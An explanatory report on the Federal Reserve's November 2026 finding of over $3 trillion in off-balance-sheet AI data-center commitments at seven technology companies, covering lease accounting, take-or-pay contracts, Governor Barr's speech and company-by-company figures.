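# The Federal Reserve's finding of $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI commitments at seven technology companies

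## What the Federal Reserve reported in November 2026

On 13 November 2026 the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, published an estimate that seven technology companies had promised to pay more than $3 trillion as part of the buildout of AI data centers, on top of the debt on their balance sheets. The estimate runs through the second quarter of 2026 and covers Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Broadcom, Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle.

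More than $1 trillion of the total is leases that the companies have signed but that have not started, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed’s first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments*. The rest, more than $2 trillion, is the Fed's combined figure for take-or-pay contracts and guarantees. Under a take-or-pay contract, a buyer pays an agreed minimum whether or not it takes the goods. The guarantees are, in particular, promises to make up the difference if a building or a stock of chips is worth less than an agreed sum on a set date. The Fed published these figures only as lower bounds. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, measured the bars on the Fed's chart and got about $1.0 trillion for the leases, $2.07 trillion for the rest and $3.07 trillion in total.

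Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are hyperscalers, meaning that they run very large data centers and rent out the computing power or use it themselves. The other two companies, Nvidia and Broadcom, design chips for these data centers. The count includes them as suppliers, which order factory capacity in advance and sometimes guarantee their customers' borrowing.

### How a binding promise can stay out of the accounts

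A company's balance sheet lists what it owns and what it owes as of a given date. The amounts it owes are its liabilities. These include debt, which is money the company has borrowed and must repay, such as bonds and bank loans. They also include obligations that aren't usually called debt, such as unpaid wages.

Many binding promises do not appear on a balance sheet. Suppose a baker owes her bank $40,000 for an oven. She signs a five-year lease, at $2,000 a month, on a second shop that a builder will finish next year, which commits her to $120,000 of rent. She also agrees to buy at least $1,000 of flour a month from a mill for two years, another $24,000, and promises a lender that she will pay off her courier's $10,000 van loan if he stops paying. She cannot back out of any of these agreements without risking a lawsuit, but her balance sheet still shows debt of $40,000, with at most a small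 entry for the guarantee. Under accounting rules, she does not yet owe anything for the shop or the flour because neither has been delivered. The guarantee adds little or nothing because nobody expects the courier to default.

Her three new promises add up to $154,000, nearly four times her debt. They are off-balance-sheet commitments, which are promises to pay, certain or conditional, that accounting rules do not yet record as a liability. The baker will get a shop and a lot of flour for most of the money and will probably never pay for the van, so she is not $194,000 in debt. But a bank about to lend her another $50,000 should consider these commitments as well as the oven loan. The Fed similarly cautioned that its off-balance-sheet figures are "not directly comparable" with debt, but it counted them because lenders should not look only at existing debt.

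### Why so much of the building happens on other companies' books

Until recently, the hyperscalers could afford to build their data centers largely with the cash their businesses brought in. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper by an economist at Columbia Business School, reports that the five hyperscalers' combined capital expenditure (spending on long-lived things such as buildings and machines) rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which for the first time is more than the five companies' combined cash flow from operations.

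These sums are large because AI campuses are expensive to build. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion, and that computing equipment makes up roughly two-thirds of the cost of a typical campus, with real estate and power infrastructure making up the rest. He projects that American construction will require about $10.3 trillion of investment over 2025–2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year, a bigger share of the economy than the canal, railroad, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms took. The projection is based on a pipeline of projects that developers can cancel. The figures for spending through 2025 do not depend on it.

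A hyperscaler that wants a data center without buying one usually signs a long lease with a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that a developer sets up to own one project and borrow against it. The developer uses the lease to get construction financing, which lenders are willing to provide because a very rich company has promised the rent. The special purpose vehicle owes the debt, and the hyperscaler has a lease on a building that it cannot use yet. According to the Fed, such arrangements let strong companies support weaker projects "without having an immediate, direct effect on the balance sheets" of the strong ones.

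Some lenders buy bonds in the public market, where prices and amounts are visible. Others provide private credit, which means loans from funds, insurers and other non-bank lenders. These loans are harder to count because outsiders often cannot see their terms. Rating agencies grade public bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Bonds with better grades are called investment grade, while those with lower grades pay more interest and are called high-yield or junk bonds.

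Van Nieuwerburgh sees both benefits and drawbacks in the shift toward separating the companies that use the computing power from the investors that own the buildings. It brings in more money than the users could raise alone, but it also adds debt at the project level and makes it harder to see who has promised what to whom.

### The Financial Stability Report and its earlier treatment of AI

The Fed watches for dangers to the financial system as a whole, though it does not supervise Amazon or Nvidia. The May edition of its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) lists this monitoring among the central bank's five functions. The Fed publishes the report twice a year to survey weak points in the system. The report does not give orders to companies or predict a crisis.

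Each edition follows the same plan. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report Overview* (2026) names four kinds of vulnerability:

- valuation pressures, where prices of stocks, bonds or property are high compared with what the assets earn
- borrowing by businesses and households
- leverage in the financial sector, which is the use of borrowed money by banks, hedge funds, insurers and the like to make investments
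- funding risks, the danger that those who lend to financial firms all ask for their money back at once

The Fed also discusses near-term risks, which are events that could hit a financial system already weakened by these standing problems. A fall in stock prices, for example, becomes dangerous when many investors have borrowed to buy stocks.

The Fed's Financial Stability Report first treated AI as a possible shock. In November 2025, policy uncertainty was the top concern among the Fed's market contacts, and sentiment about AI was a new one, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed* (2025). *Fed survey* (2025), from the Wisconsin accountants' institute WICPA, reported that 30% of the contacts named AI. They feared that enthusiasm for AI had driven recent stock gains and that a change in sentiment could bring "large losses". The November report separately discussed the use of AI in algorithmic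 trading. By May 2026, the Fed included AI among the near-term risks, along with private credit, an oil shock, geopolitics and persistent inflation, according to Independent Banker's *Fed's Financial Stability Report highlights key risks* (2026).

Six months later the Fed added a section titled "Leverage in the Data Center Buildout". Lichtenberg found nothing like it in the five previous editions, going back to 2024. The chapter-by-chapter summary in *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网* (樊, 2026), written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the material on data centers under borrowing by businesses and households. The Fed still worried that AI stocks might drop, but it had added a concern about who owes money for the buildings and chips. That concern would remain even if stock prices held steady for a while.

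The report uses information available up to 28 October 2026, but its chart of the seven companies' commitments stops at the end of June and so omits any they signed over the summer.

### The borrowing that does show up

The Fed counted ordinary debt as well as off-balance-sheet commitments. Borrowers issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing, the Fed's term for this kind of infrastructure, between January and October 2026. That is about five times the $130 billion issued in all of 2023.

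The change looks just as steep as a share of the bond market. Among investment-grade companies outside finance, borrowing for advanced computing made up less than 6% of new debt in 2023 and about 31% in 2026. Investors who buy a broad fund of investment-grade corporate bonds are now lending a good deal to the AI industry, whatever their view of it.

All of these figures measure issuance, the new debt that borrowers take on during a period. The Fed also estimated outstanding debt, the amount borrowers still owe on a given date. For advanced computing, that was more than $1.1 trillion in October 2026. Adding 2026 issuance to this total would count much of that year's debt twice, because it is still unpaid. The estimate of outstanding debt covers only debt sold in the public bond market. It excludes private credit deals, which the Fed acknowledged make the full amount hard to measure. EconoTimes'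 *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) cites another estimate, which uses a different definition and puts AI-related issuance in 2026 at $599 billion.

According to the Federal Reserve's summary, total U.S. business debt is still falling slowly relative to GDP, though it remains in the top quarter of its historical range. The AI boom has changed who is borrowing and for what much more than it has changed the total amount.

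The seven companies' recorded debt is a different figure from the $1.1 trillion, which covers advanced-computing debt from any borrower in the public market. Press accounts of the recorded debt conflict. EconoTimes wrote on 28 November that it had exceeded $800 billion through the second quarter of 2026, but Lichtenberg quotes Michael Barr, a member of the Fed's Board of Governors, as saying on 16 November that it "is expected to exceed $800 billion before year's end". Barr's version is more reliable because he was citing the Fed's own report three days after its release, and it would be odd to describe the threshold as expected by December if the companies had crossed it by June. EconoTimes probably attached a year-end projection to the date at which the Fed's chart ends. In either case, the off-balance-sheet commitments are several times as large as the recorded debt and have grown faster.

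### What the Fed's market contacts were worried about

The report also includes a survey by staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In September and October, they asked 23 contacts at broker-dealers, banks, investment funds and advisory firms which shocks could most threaten financial stability over the next 12 to 18 months. AI was the most common answer, given by 87% of them, up from 50% of the 20 contacts in the spring survey.

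About 20 of 23 contacts named AI in the fall, compared with 10 of 20 in the spring. If WICPA's 30% refers to the 23 people the Fed surveyed in November 2025, about 7 of them named AI that year. One person's answer changes the latest result by more than four percentage points. The New York Fed approaches these contacts for market intelligence and does not select them at random, so a margin of error can't be calculated. Still, an increase from about 7 to 20 in a group of that size is too large to be explained by one or two people changing their minds.

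It is less clear what the 20 had in mind. According to 樊, the answers under the heading of AI included high stock valuations, cyberattacks that use AI, and complicated forms of financing. Someone worried only about an AI-driven attack on a bank would therefore count toward the 87%, as would someone worried about Oracle's leases. These concerns also overlap with other answers in the survey. 信報財經新聞's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*, from the Hong Kong business press, reports that 52% named a broad correction in risky assets, 48% a further rise in long-term interest rates, and 43% each named cyberattacks and the sustainability of government debt. Although more contacts named AI than any other risk, they ranked cyberattacks and government debt as the most severe.

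The survey is decent evidence that people who handle large sums of money are thinking about AI, and that they were thinking about it much less a year earlier. It is weak evidence about how likely a crash is, and even weaker evidence about the $3 trillion. The Fed states that the answers do not represent the views of the Board or the New York Fed. The respondents answered before Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia on 12 November.

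### Governor Barr's speech in Milan

Three days after the report came out, Barr spoke in Milan about AI and financial stability (Barr 2026, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*). Most of the headlines about $3 trillion come from this speech, though many were less careful than Barr, who called the figure the "potential maximum nominal value" of the obligations. This is the most that the companies could have to pay, with no discount for payments due in later years.

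Barr compared the AI boom with an earlier one in telecommunications. From 1995, telecom companies borrowed heavily to build broadband networks, and many investors lost money when demand did not arrive in time. According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026), Barr said that the large cloud companies had not yet passed the telecom companies' totals for cumulative investment and debt issuance. The Fed's report said that the current cycle may soon overtake the earlier one in the pace of investment. Until this year, the large cloud companies needed to borrow much less than the telecom companies had, because they could rely more on their own cash flow.

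Barr also described circular financing, in which a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees a customer that then buys from it. Large cloud companies and makers of graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, hold more than $100 billion of shares in AI developers and young cloud companies. If a chipmaker invests $1 billion in a start-up that spends the money on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker has made a sale, but no outside customer has yet paid for anything. Barr did not call this improper. He said the stakes are a fairly small part of the investors' balance sheets, but the money is essential to the start-ups, and paying customers must eventually replace the vendors as its source. Some of the larger companies have also guaranteed the resale value of chips or data centers that a borrower has pledged for a loan. If the borrower defaults and the lender sells the collateral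 at a low price, the guarantor covers the loss.

Despite the size of the figure, direct losses worried him less, because the amount of debt behind the boom is still limited and the largest banks have strong capital, the cushion of shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. By the Fed's count, those banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the companies and vehicles involved. His first reason is weaker than his second because it relies on recorded debt, and the Fed had just reported that the big companies' exposure may be much larger than their recorded liabilities.

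Barr worried more that a fall in prices could lead to forced selling. Hedge funds have borrowed heavily, and after a sharp reversal they might have to sell quickly, which would push prices down further and set off more sales. He argued that complicated financing makes such a selloff worse because, once investors turn nervous, "it is hard to know where risk resides." He urged banks to monitor trading partners with large bets on AI. He also thought that AI could raise productivity and living standards over time. But disappointing returns, he thought, could slow the economy even without a financial disruption, as companies cut investment and households and firms spent less.

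On the same day, the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, said that the Board's staff had begun to model scenarios for AI that range from a boom in growth to a disappointment.

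## Leases that are signed but have not started

About a third of the Fed's total is leases that have not yet commenced. These are binding contracts to rent a building or equipment that the landlord has not yet made available to the tenant. American accounting rules define the commencement date as the day the landlord hands over the asset. That day may be years after the signing, and it may be before the first rent is due, because some landlords allow a few free months.

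A data center is usually handed over once the building is finished, the cooling works and the power is on, according to *Leases Not Yet Commenced*, an explainer from the newsletter Second Order (Sean, 2026). If a company signs a lease in 2026 on a hall that opens in 2029, the rent appears only in a footnote to its accounts for three years.

The footnote is easy to miss because companies label it differently. Microsoft gives the amount in a sentence below its table of lease payments, Meta puts it in a note on contractual commitments, and Amazon lists it year by year in a table. All three amounts are nominal and generally leave out charges that vary with use, such as electricity.

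### What the tenant records at handover

In 2019, public companies began to apply ASC 842, the American rule on leases maintained by the Financial Accounting Standards Board. Until then, they could keep most ordinary rental agreements off the balance sheet for their full term. ASC 842 requires companies to put any lease of more than a year on the balance sheet, but only once the lease has started.

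When a tenant signs a lease, it records nothing on its balance sheet apart from any deposit or rent it pays in advance. On the commencement date, it records a liability equal to the present value of the payments it still has to make. It also records a right-of-use asset of about the same size, for the right to occupy the building during the lease. Shareholders' equity barely changes that day because the two entries roughly cancel out, but the company's liabilities rise relative to its equity.

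The delay makes sense because a tenant normally owes no rent if the landlord never finishes the building. However, a tenant that controls the building during construction, for example because it can buy the unfinished structure at any time, must account for the construction as if it were the owner.

### From $15 billion to $10.4 billion

Present value is what future payments are worth today. A company that owes $1 billion in a year's time could put aside less than $1 billion now and let the interest make up the rest. For a series of equal payments at the end of each year, the formula is:

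PV = P × [1 − (1 + r)^−n] / r

Here P is the yearly payment, r is the discount rate and n is the number of years. For a 15-year lease at $1 billion a year, the tenant reports 15 × $1 billion, or $15 billion, in the footnote before the lease starts. At a rate of 5%, (1.05)^−15 is about 0.481, so the formula gives $1 billion × 0.519 / 0.05, or about $10.4 billion. The tenant puts this liability on its balance sheet at handover. It will still pay $15 billion over the life of the lease, and will treat the other $4.6 billion as interest in its accounts.

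The liability depends a good deal on the discount rate. At 7%, the same lease produces a liability of only $9.1 billion. Tenants often cannot work out the interest rate implicit in the rent, so they use the rate at which they could borrow a similar sum against collateral. A company with weak credit therefore records a smaller liability than one with strong credit for the same rent.

In its annual report for the year to 30 June 2026, Microsoft listed $89.7 billion of future payments on finance leases that had already started. The leases had an average of 13 years left, and discounting the payments at an average rate of 4.5% produced a liability of $66.6 billion, or about 74 cents per dollar of payments. At the same ratio, Microsoft's $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet started would become roughly $244 billion of liabilities. These would be added over several years, and the ratio would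 be lower for longer leases.

### Operating leases and finance leases

ASC 842 divides leases into finance leases and operating leases. A finance lease is similar to a purchase on credit. A lease is a finance lease if, for example, it covers the major part of the asset's remaining life, which companies commonly take to mean 75% or more, or if the present value of the rent is nearly the full value of the asset. Leases that meet none of the rule's tests are operating leases.

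Operating and finance leases both create a liability at handover, but in different places on the balance sheet. Microsoft reports operating leases on their own lines, with $24.2 billion of right-of-use assets at the end of June 2026. It includes finance-lease assets in property and equipment, and the $66.6 billion it owes on those leases in other liabilities. The balance-sheet lines labeled as leases therefore show only the smaller part of what Microsoft owes on its leases.

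The type of lease also changes the yearly expense. If the $1 billion lease above is an operating lease, the tenant reports a $1 billion expense every year. If it is a finance lease, the tenant writes off the $10.4 billion asset in equal yearly amounts and adds interest on the unpaid liability, so the expense falls from about $1.21 billion in the first year to $0.74 billion in the last. The total expense over the lease is $15 billion either way.

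A change in an estimate can move a lease from one class to the other. At the start of July 2026, Microsoft extended the life it assumes for its data centers and offices from 15 years to 25, according to the trade site btw.media. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's future leases will be operating leases, which the company leaves out of its capital expenditure. CFO Dive reported that this was largely why Microsoft lowered its 2026 capital expenditure forecast from $190 billion to about $175 billion without changing its building plans.

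### How a short first term shrinks the figure

A tenant records only the payments for the lease term, which includes a renewal period only if the tenant is "reasonably certain" to renew. The rating agency Moody's, in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), takes this to mean a likelihood of more than 70%.

Suppose the 15-year lease is instead a four-year lease with options to renew up to year 15, for the same building and yearly rent. The tenant may well expect to stay, but if it cannot claim to be reasonably certain that it will renew, the footnote shows $4 billion and the liability at handover is about $3.5 billion.

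Meta has a lease of this kind on its Louisiana campus. It committed to about $12.3 billion of rent over initial four-year terms starting in 2029, with options to extend to 20 years. At the same yearly rent, 20 years would total more than $60 billion. The landlord's lenders could hardly rely on four years of rent to repay the cost of the campus, so Meta also guaranteed part of the buildings' value in case it leaves.

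Moody's does not accuse Meta of breaking the rule. The chips and other main components in a data center last about four to six years, so renewing the lease also means buying a new generation of equipment, which costs much more than the rent. A company can honestly say that it does not know what it will want in 2033. But Meta will either renew and pay more rent or leave and perhaps owe money on the guarantee, and the recorded figure includes neither cost. For leases built this way, the footnote understates what the tenant will probably pay.

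### What each company has signed

Using the filings closest to 30 June 2026, Cape Fear Advisors found that the seven companies had signed $1.14 trillion of leases that had not yet started. Microsoft had the most, at $329.1 billion, mostly for data centers. Its leases run for 1 to 20 years and start between its fiscal years 2027 and 2033. *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (Murugaboopathy, 2026), a Reuters analysis, lists the amounts for all five hyperscalers.

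| Company | Date | Leases not yet commenced | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30 June 2026 | $329.1 billion | 30% |
| Meta | 30 June 2026 | $279.0 billion | 26% |
| Oracle | 31 May 2026 | $260 billion | 24% |
| Amazon | 30 June 2026 | $137.2 billion | 13% |
| Alphabet | 30 June 2026 | $85.2 billion | 8% |

These add up to $1.09 trillion. The other $50 billion or so in the rebuilt total presumably belongs to Nvidia and Broadcom. Amazon's figure is the hardest to interpret because the company also leases warehouses, offices, aircraft and vehicles. That could be one reason the Fed's chart shows only about $1.0 trillion of leases, but the Fed did not publish the company figures needed to check this.

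The five hyperscalers had recorded about $285 billion of lease liabilities by then, roughly a quarter of the $1.09 trillion in their footnotes. Murugaboopathy cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable, because only the recorded liabilities are discounted. If Microsoft's ratio of 74 cents per dollar held for all five, the footnote amount would become about $810 billion of liabilities, still nearly three times what they had recorded.

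Oracle has signed the most relative to its size. Its $260 billion in leases that have not started is nearly seven times the lease liabilities it had recorded. Most of these leases run for 15 to 19 years, which works out at about $14 billion to $17 billion a year once all of them have started. In February Moody's rated Oracle Baa2, the second-lowest investment grade, with a negative outlook, while Microsoft had the top grade. At the end of May Oracle's borrowings were about 4.4 times its yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. Including leases that had already started, the ratio was about 5.7. Neither figure includes the $260 billion, but S&P, another rating agency, included all of it in its forecast of Oracle's debt.

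### How fast the commitments have grown

According to Moody's, the five hyperscalers had $231 billion of leases that had not yet started at the end of 2024 and $662 billion at the end of 2025. The total grew by almost two-thirds between then and the middle of 2026.

The growth came from different companies at different times. Oracle's total more than doubled in one quarter, from about $100 billion in August 2025 to $248 billion in November, according to a news summary from MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. It has changed little since. Meta's total was $35.3 billion in March 2025 and $58.1 billion that September, according to the data site opencapital.sh. It then rose to $182.9 billion in March 2026 and $279.0 billion in June, an increase of $96 billion in three months, as btw.media reported. Microsoft disclosed $92.7 billion in June 2025, and its total grew to about three and a half times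 that in a year.

The pace of new lease commitments increased. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* reported that Microsoft and Meta had each added nearly $50 billion in commitments in a quarter. Microsoft alone added $132.5 billion in the quarter to June, according to Fierce Network's *Microsoft Azure crosses $100B mark as growth hits four-year high*.

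The Fed's figure for leases was well out of date when it was published, because its chart ends in June and the companies have signed a good deal more since then. Using the latest filings as of 22 November, Sean calculates a total of about $1.304 trillion for the five hyperscalers, some $214 billion more than at mid-year. Meta's total rose 27.5% in the quarter and Alphabet's rose 53.2%, which implies totals of about $356 billion for Meta and $131 billion for Alphabet. Most of Meta's increase probably comes from $68 billion of data center leases it signed in July, with terms of 18 to 20 years.

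### Why companies rent what they could build

A hyperscaler with excellent credit can usually borrow more cheaply than its landlord, and the landlord also wants a profit. Renting for 15 or 20 years will therefore often cost more than owning, so the tenant needs a reason to pay the difference.

Time is probably the main reason to lease. Microsoft told investors in July that it was on track to roughly double its capacity in two years and still could not keep up with demand. A developer that already has land, permits and a grid connection can save a tenant years. The grid connection is the hardest of these to get. Data Center Frontier's *Land & Expand* (2026), a trade-press survey of recent deals, ranks access to power first among the factors shaping them, ahead of customer commitments and financing. A company that needs many sites at once can also add the staff and suppliers of several developers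 to its own.

Leasing also takes less cash at the start. When a tenant leases the building, the developer and its lenders can cover about a third of the campus's cost, or roughly $14 billion per gigawatt by Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate. The tenant usually still has to buy the computing equipment.

Flexibility is a more doubtful advantage. A tenant with a four-year lease can leave a site that has become too small, too expensive or unsuited to its chips. But Moody's points out that large lease commitments also reduce a company's flexibility, because it cannot sell or borrow against a building it does not own. Oracle gets little flexibility from a lease of 15 to 19 years.

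Some critics suspect that companies lease to hide debt, which is more plausible for leases with short first terms than for ordinary long ones. When the first term is short, much of the expected rent may stay off the balance sheet even after the tenant moves in. Hiding debt is a weak motive for an ordinary long lease, because the liability appears on the balance sheet when the landlord hands over the property, and rating agencies look at the footnote before then. *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, notes that companies finance a rising share of AI construction with long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements.

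### How a signed lease raises a construction loan

The promise of rent from a company such as Microsoft is what persuades lenders to finance a developer's building. The usual sequence goes like this:

1. The developer secures the land and the power supply, and sets up a special purpose vehicle.
2. The hyperscaler signs a lease with the vehicle, often before construction starts.
3. The lender checks the tenant's credit, the length of the lease and the ways in which the tenant could get out of it. It then agrees to a loan, with the building and the future rent as collateral.
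4. The lender pays out the loan in stages as construction advances.
5. After handover the tenant starts to pay rent, and the developer uses it to repay the loan or to replace the loan with longer-term bonds.

The lease also determines how much the developer can borrow. Suppose the tenant will pay $1 billion a year for 15 years and cover the running costs itself. The lender wants a cushion, so it requires the rent to be at least 1.25 times the yearly loan payment, which limits the payment to $800 million. At an interest rate of 7% over 15 years, that payment supports a loan of about $7.3 billion. If the tenant's credit is so good that the lender accepts 6%, the developer can borrow about $7.8 billion against the same rent, roughly half a billion dollars more.

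In this example, the tenant's footnote shows $15 billion and the special purpose vehicle owes $7.3 billion. Adding the two would count much of the same money twice, because the rent repays the loan. Lichtenberg reports that investors in the riskier slices of such debt include bond funds and life insurers. These investors depend on the tenant even though they have no contract with it.

The lender also takes the risk that the developer fails to deliver the building, in which case even a tenant with the highest possible credit rating owes no rent. Lenders therefore often ask the developer or the builder to promise to finish the work.

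### Buildings that arrive late

The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that a site the developer STACK Infrastructure is building for Oracle has been delayed to 2029 because it has no gas pipeline. During such a delay, the lease has not started, so the tenant records no liability and the rent stays in the footnote. The developer still has to pay interest but receives no rent. On the $7.3 billion loan above, a year's delay would cost about $500 million if the developer had already drawn the full amount.

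Leases on new buildings often give the tenant a discount if delivery is late, and a right to walk away if the delay passes a final deadline. If the tenant walks away, it pays no rent and its commitment disappears from the footnote. The $1.14 trillion therefore depends on the landlords as well as the tenants, since it is the rent that will fall due if every developer delivers.

Delays also make the footnote total harder to interpret, because a lease that should have started by now still counts toward it. But delays cannot explain much of the recent growth. Even if none of the leases in Microsoft's June 2025 footnote had started by June 2026, they would account for only $92.7 billion of the $329.1 billion total. At least $236 billion must have come from new or enlarged contracts.

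### Leases that the tenant can cancel

ASC 842 treats a right to cancel much like an option to renew. If the tenant can leave early and is not reasonably certain to stay, the lease term ends on the date it could leave, and the tenant adds the exit fee to what it records. Suppose the tenant in the 15-year example can cancel after five years for a fee of $1 billion. It would record five years of rent plus the fee, which have a present value of about $5.1 billion at 5%, compared with $10.4 billion without the right to cancel. The lower figure is a fair measure of what the tenant is bound to pay, but the tenant may pay much more if it stays beyond five years.

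Some of the signed contracts in the footnotes are also conditional. Microsoft says that part of its $329.1 billion is subject to "certain contractual conditions being met," but does not name the conditions or say how much of the total depends on them. The corresponding sentence in its report for June 2025 had no such qualification, so some of the growth in Microsoft's figure may come from agreements that are easier to get out of than the earlier ones.

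Microsoft's total may include rent that never falls due. Because of the short first terms at Meta, its total leaves out rent that the company will probably pay. The same footnote figure can therefore represent quite different commitments at two companies.

### Space that the tenant passes on to an AI lab

A hyperscaler often rents a data center because an AI lab wants the computing power. If it sublets the space to the lab, it still owes the landlord the full rent, and under ASC 842 it keeps recording the full liability unless the landlord releases it from the obligation. More often, the hyperscaler fills the building with its own equipment and sells computing to the lab as a service instead of subletting, and its lease with the landlord does not change.

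The hyperscaler takes the risk that the lab's contract will end before the lease does. If the lab signs up for five years and the lease runs for 15 at $1 billion a year, the hyperscaler has $10 billion of rent to cover from other customers. According to Murugaboopathy, Oracle has warned investors that the length, renewal terms and pricing of its data center leases may not match its customers' contracts, and that it could suffer if customers do not renew or cannot meet their obligations. Oracle's leases grew most in the months when OpenAI was signing very large computing contracts, so much of the rent probably depends on OpenAI.

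Microsoft's accounts point to a similar gap. At the end of June it had $678 billion of commercial revenue under contract but not yet earned, about twice the value of its leases not yet commenced. The footnote on leases does not account for this large offset. However, the customer contracts last about 2.3 years on average, weighted by value, while the leases run for up to 20. The contracts also cover office software and much else that has little to do with the new buildings. Most of Microsoft's customers have renewed for years and may well continue to, but Microsoft must pay rent for the later years of the leases even if they don't.

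## Purchase contracts that must be paid whether or not the goods are used

Most of the Fed's total is money the seven companies have promised for goods and services they have ordered but not yet received. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the total from company filings and found $3.18 trillion, of which $1.93 trillion, or about 61%, was purchase and supply contracts. Much of this money will go to makers of chips and memory, and it is due much sooner than the rent on a 15-year lease.

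### How firmly an order binds the buyer

A purchase commitment is an agreement to buy something that the seller has not yet delivered. How much the buyer must pay depends on the terms. The baker from the earlier example could place a firm order for 500 kilograms of flour to arrive on 1 March. If she backs out, she breaks the contract, and the mill can sue for its losses, which may be much less than the price if it finds another customer. With a cancellable order, she can withdraw until a set date, perhaps for a fee. Under a minimum-volume contract, she can take as much flour as she likes each month but must pay for at least $1,000 worth.

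Her minimum-volume contract is a take-or-pay contract if she owes the $1,000 even in a month when she takes no flour. American courts have usually treated that payment as one of two ways to carry out the contract, not as compensation for breaking it, so the mill can collect the full amount without looking for another buyer. Many of these contracts let the buyer wait until a later year to take goods it has paid for, but this helps only if demand recovers.

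Some of the contracts that Lichtenberg calls take-or-pay may be ordinary firm orders. In its filing for the quarter to June, Alphabet (2026) mentions take-or-pay terms only for electricity. It doesn't say whether its much larger contracts for equipment are firm orders, minimum volumes or a mix of both.

### Why an order is not yet a liability

When a company orders a server, the supplier owes it a server and the company owes the supplier money. Accounting rules leave both promises off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers, because neither side has done anything yet and the promises are worth about the same. When the server arrives, the buyer records it as an asset and the unpaid price as a liability. At the end of June 2026, Alphabet's balance sheet included $16.2 billion for property and equipment it had received but not yet paid for. Its contracts for future deliveries came to $707.0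 billion.

The American rule on commitments, ASC 440, requires companies to disclose some of these contracts in the footnotes. It defines an unconditional purchase obligation as a duty to pay fixed or minimum amounts in the future for goods or services. A company must disclose one that is not on its balance sheet if all of the following are true:

- the contract has more than a year left to run
- the buyer cannot realistically cancel it
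- the contract helped to arrange financing for the facilities that will supply the goods

The buyer must then describe the contract, give the fixed amount in total and for each of the next five years, and report how much it bought in the periods its accounts cover. It does not have to discount the payments to present value.

The financing test suits pipelines and power plants, but many ordinary supply contracts don't meet it. Large companies usually disclose those contracts anyway, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to discuss their major cash needs. Until 2021 the SEC also required a standard table of contractual obligations. Companies now choose their own format, so one may include its open purchase orders while another leaves them out. The $1.93 trillion is therefore a sum of figures that the companies compiled differently.

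### When the buyer has to record a loss

American inventory rules can require a company to record a loss on a purchase contract before the goods arrive. Suppose a company has agreed to pay $1,000 for a part that it will resell or build into its products, and it can now recover only $600 from that part. If the order is firm and the company has not hedged it, the company must record the $400 loss right away, unless customers have already signed firm contracts at prices that cover the cost.

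The rules are more lenient about things a company buys for its own use. International standards, which most large European companies follow, require a company to record a loss on any contract that will cost more than it brings in, but American standards have no such general requirement. A hyperscaler that has ordered too many servers usually takes delivery and records them at full cost. It writes them down only if it no longer expects to earn back the recorded value of the whole group of assets they belong to. If it has contracted for electricity it cannot use, it generally records the loss when it stops using the supply or ends the contract.

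Nvidia buys parts for products it sells, so it would report losses on surplus orders sooner than Alphabet, which installs most of its equipment in its own data centers. A downturn could be well under way before it showed up in the hyperscalers' profits.

Nvidia has already had a small loss of this kind. In the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, which ended in July 2026, it recorded a $0.4 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase obligations on the H200, an AI chip (Nvidia, 2026). The US government had licensed small shipments to China, but the Chinese government restricted the sales. The charge was about 0.2% of Nvidia's revenue for the half-year.

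### Alphabet's $707 billion

Alphabet accounts for more than a third of the $1.93 trillion. Its commitments are about seven times its long-term debt of $98.2 billion. They cover contracts with more than a year left. Alphabet says the "significant majority" are long-term agreements with suppliers to reserve future production capacity for technical infrastructure and components. The rest are for data center electricity and content licenses.

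Alphabet expects to complete most of the supply and content contracts by 2030. The energy contracts run for 2 to 26 years, with the last ending in 2054, and Alphabet would owe substantial fees for ending them early. If it paid the whole $707.0 billion evenly by the end of 2030, it would pay about $157 billion a year.

Alphabet's supply contracts commit it, several years ahead, to spending equal to a large part of the $195 billion to $205 billion it planned for capital expenditure in 2026. Most of these payments will count as capital expenditure when the equipment arrives, so adding the commitments to a forecast of Alphabet's capital expenditure would count much of the same money twice.

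Alphabet's commitments are also very new. A broader total, which includes open purchase orders, grew by nearly $500 billion in three months to $811 billion at the end of June, according to Shopifreaks' *Alphabet’s contracted future spending commitments reach $811B at the end of June* (2026), a news item based on Bloomberg's reporting. About $200.7 billion of that was short-term. The $104 billion difference between the two totals is presumably orders and contracts with less than a year to run. If the Fed's chart had stopped in March, its figure for contracts and guarantees might have been around a fifth lower because of Alphabet alone.

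### Nvidia's orders for memory and factory capacity

Nvidia relies on other companies to manufacture its chips. Colette Kress, then its chief financial officer and now its interim chief executive, said the latest increase in its advance orders was mainly for memory and would help meet demand for "the next several years" (quoted in Peddie, *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*).

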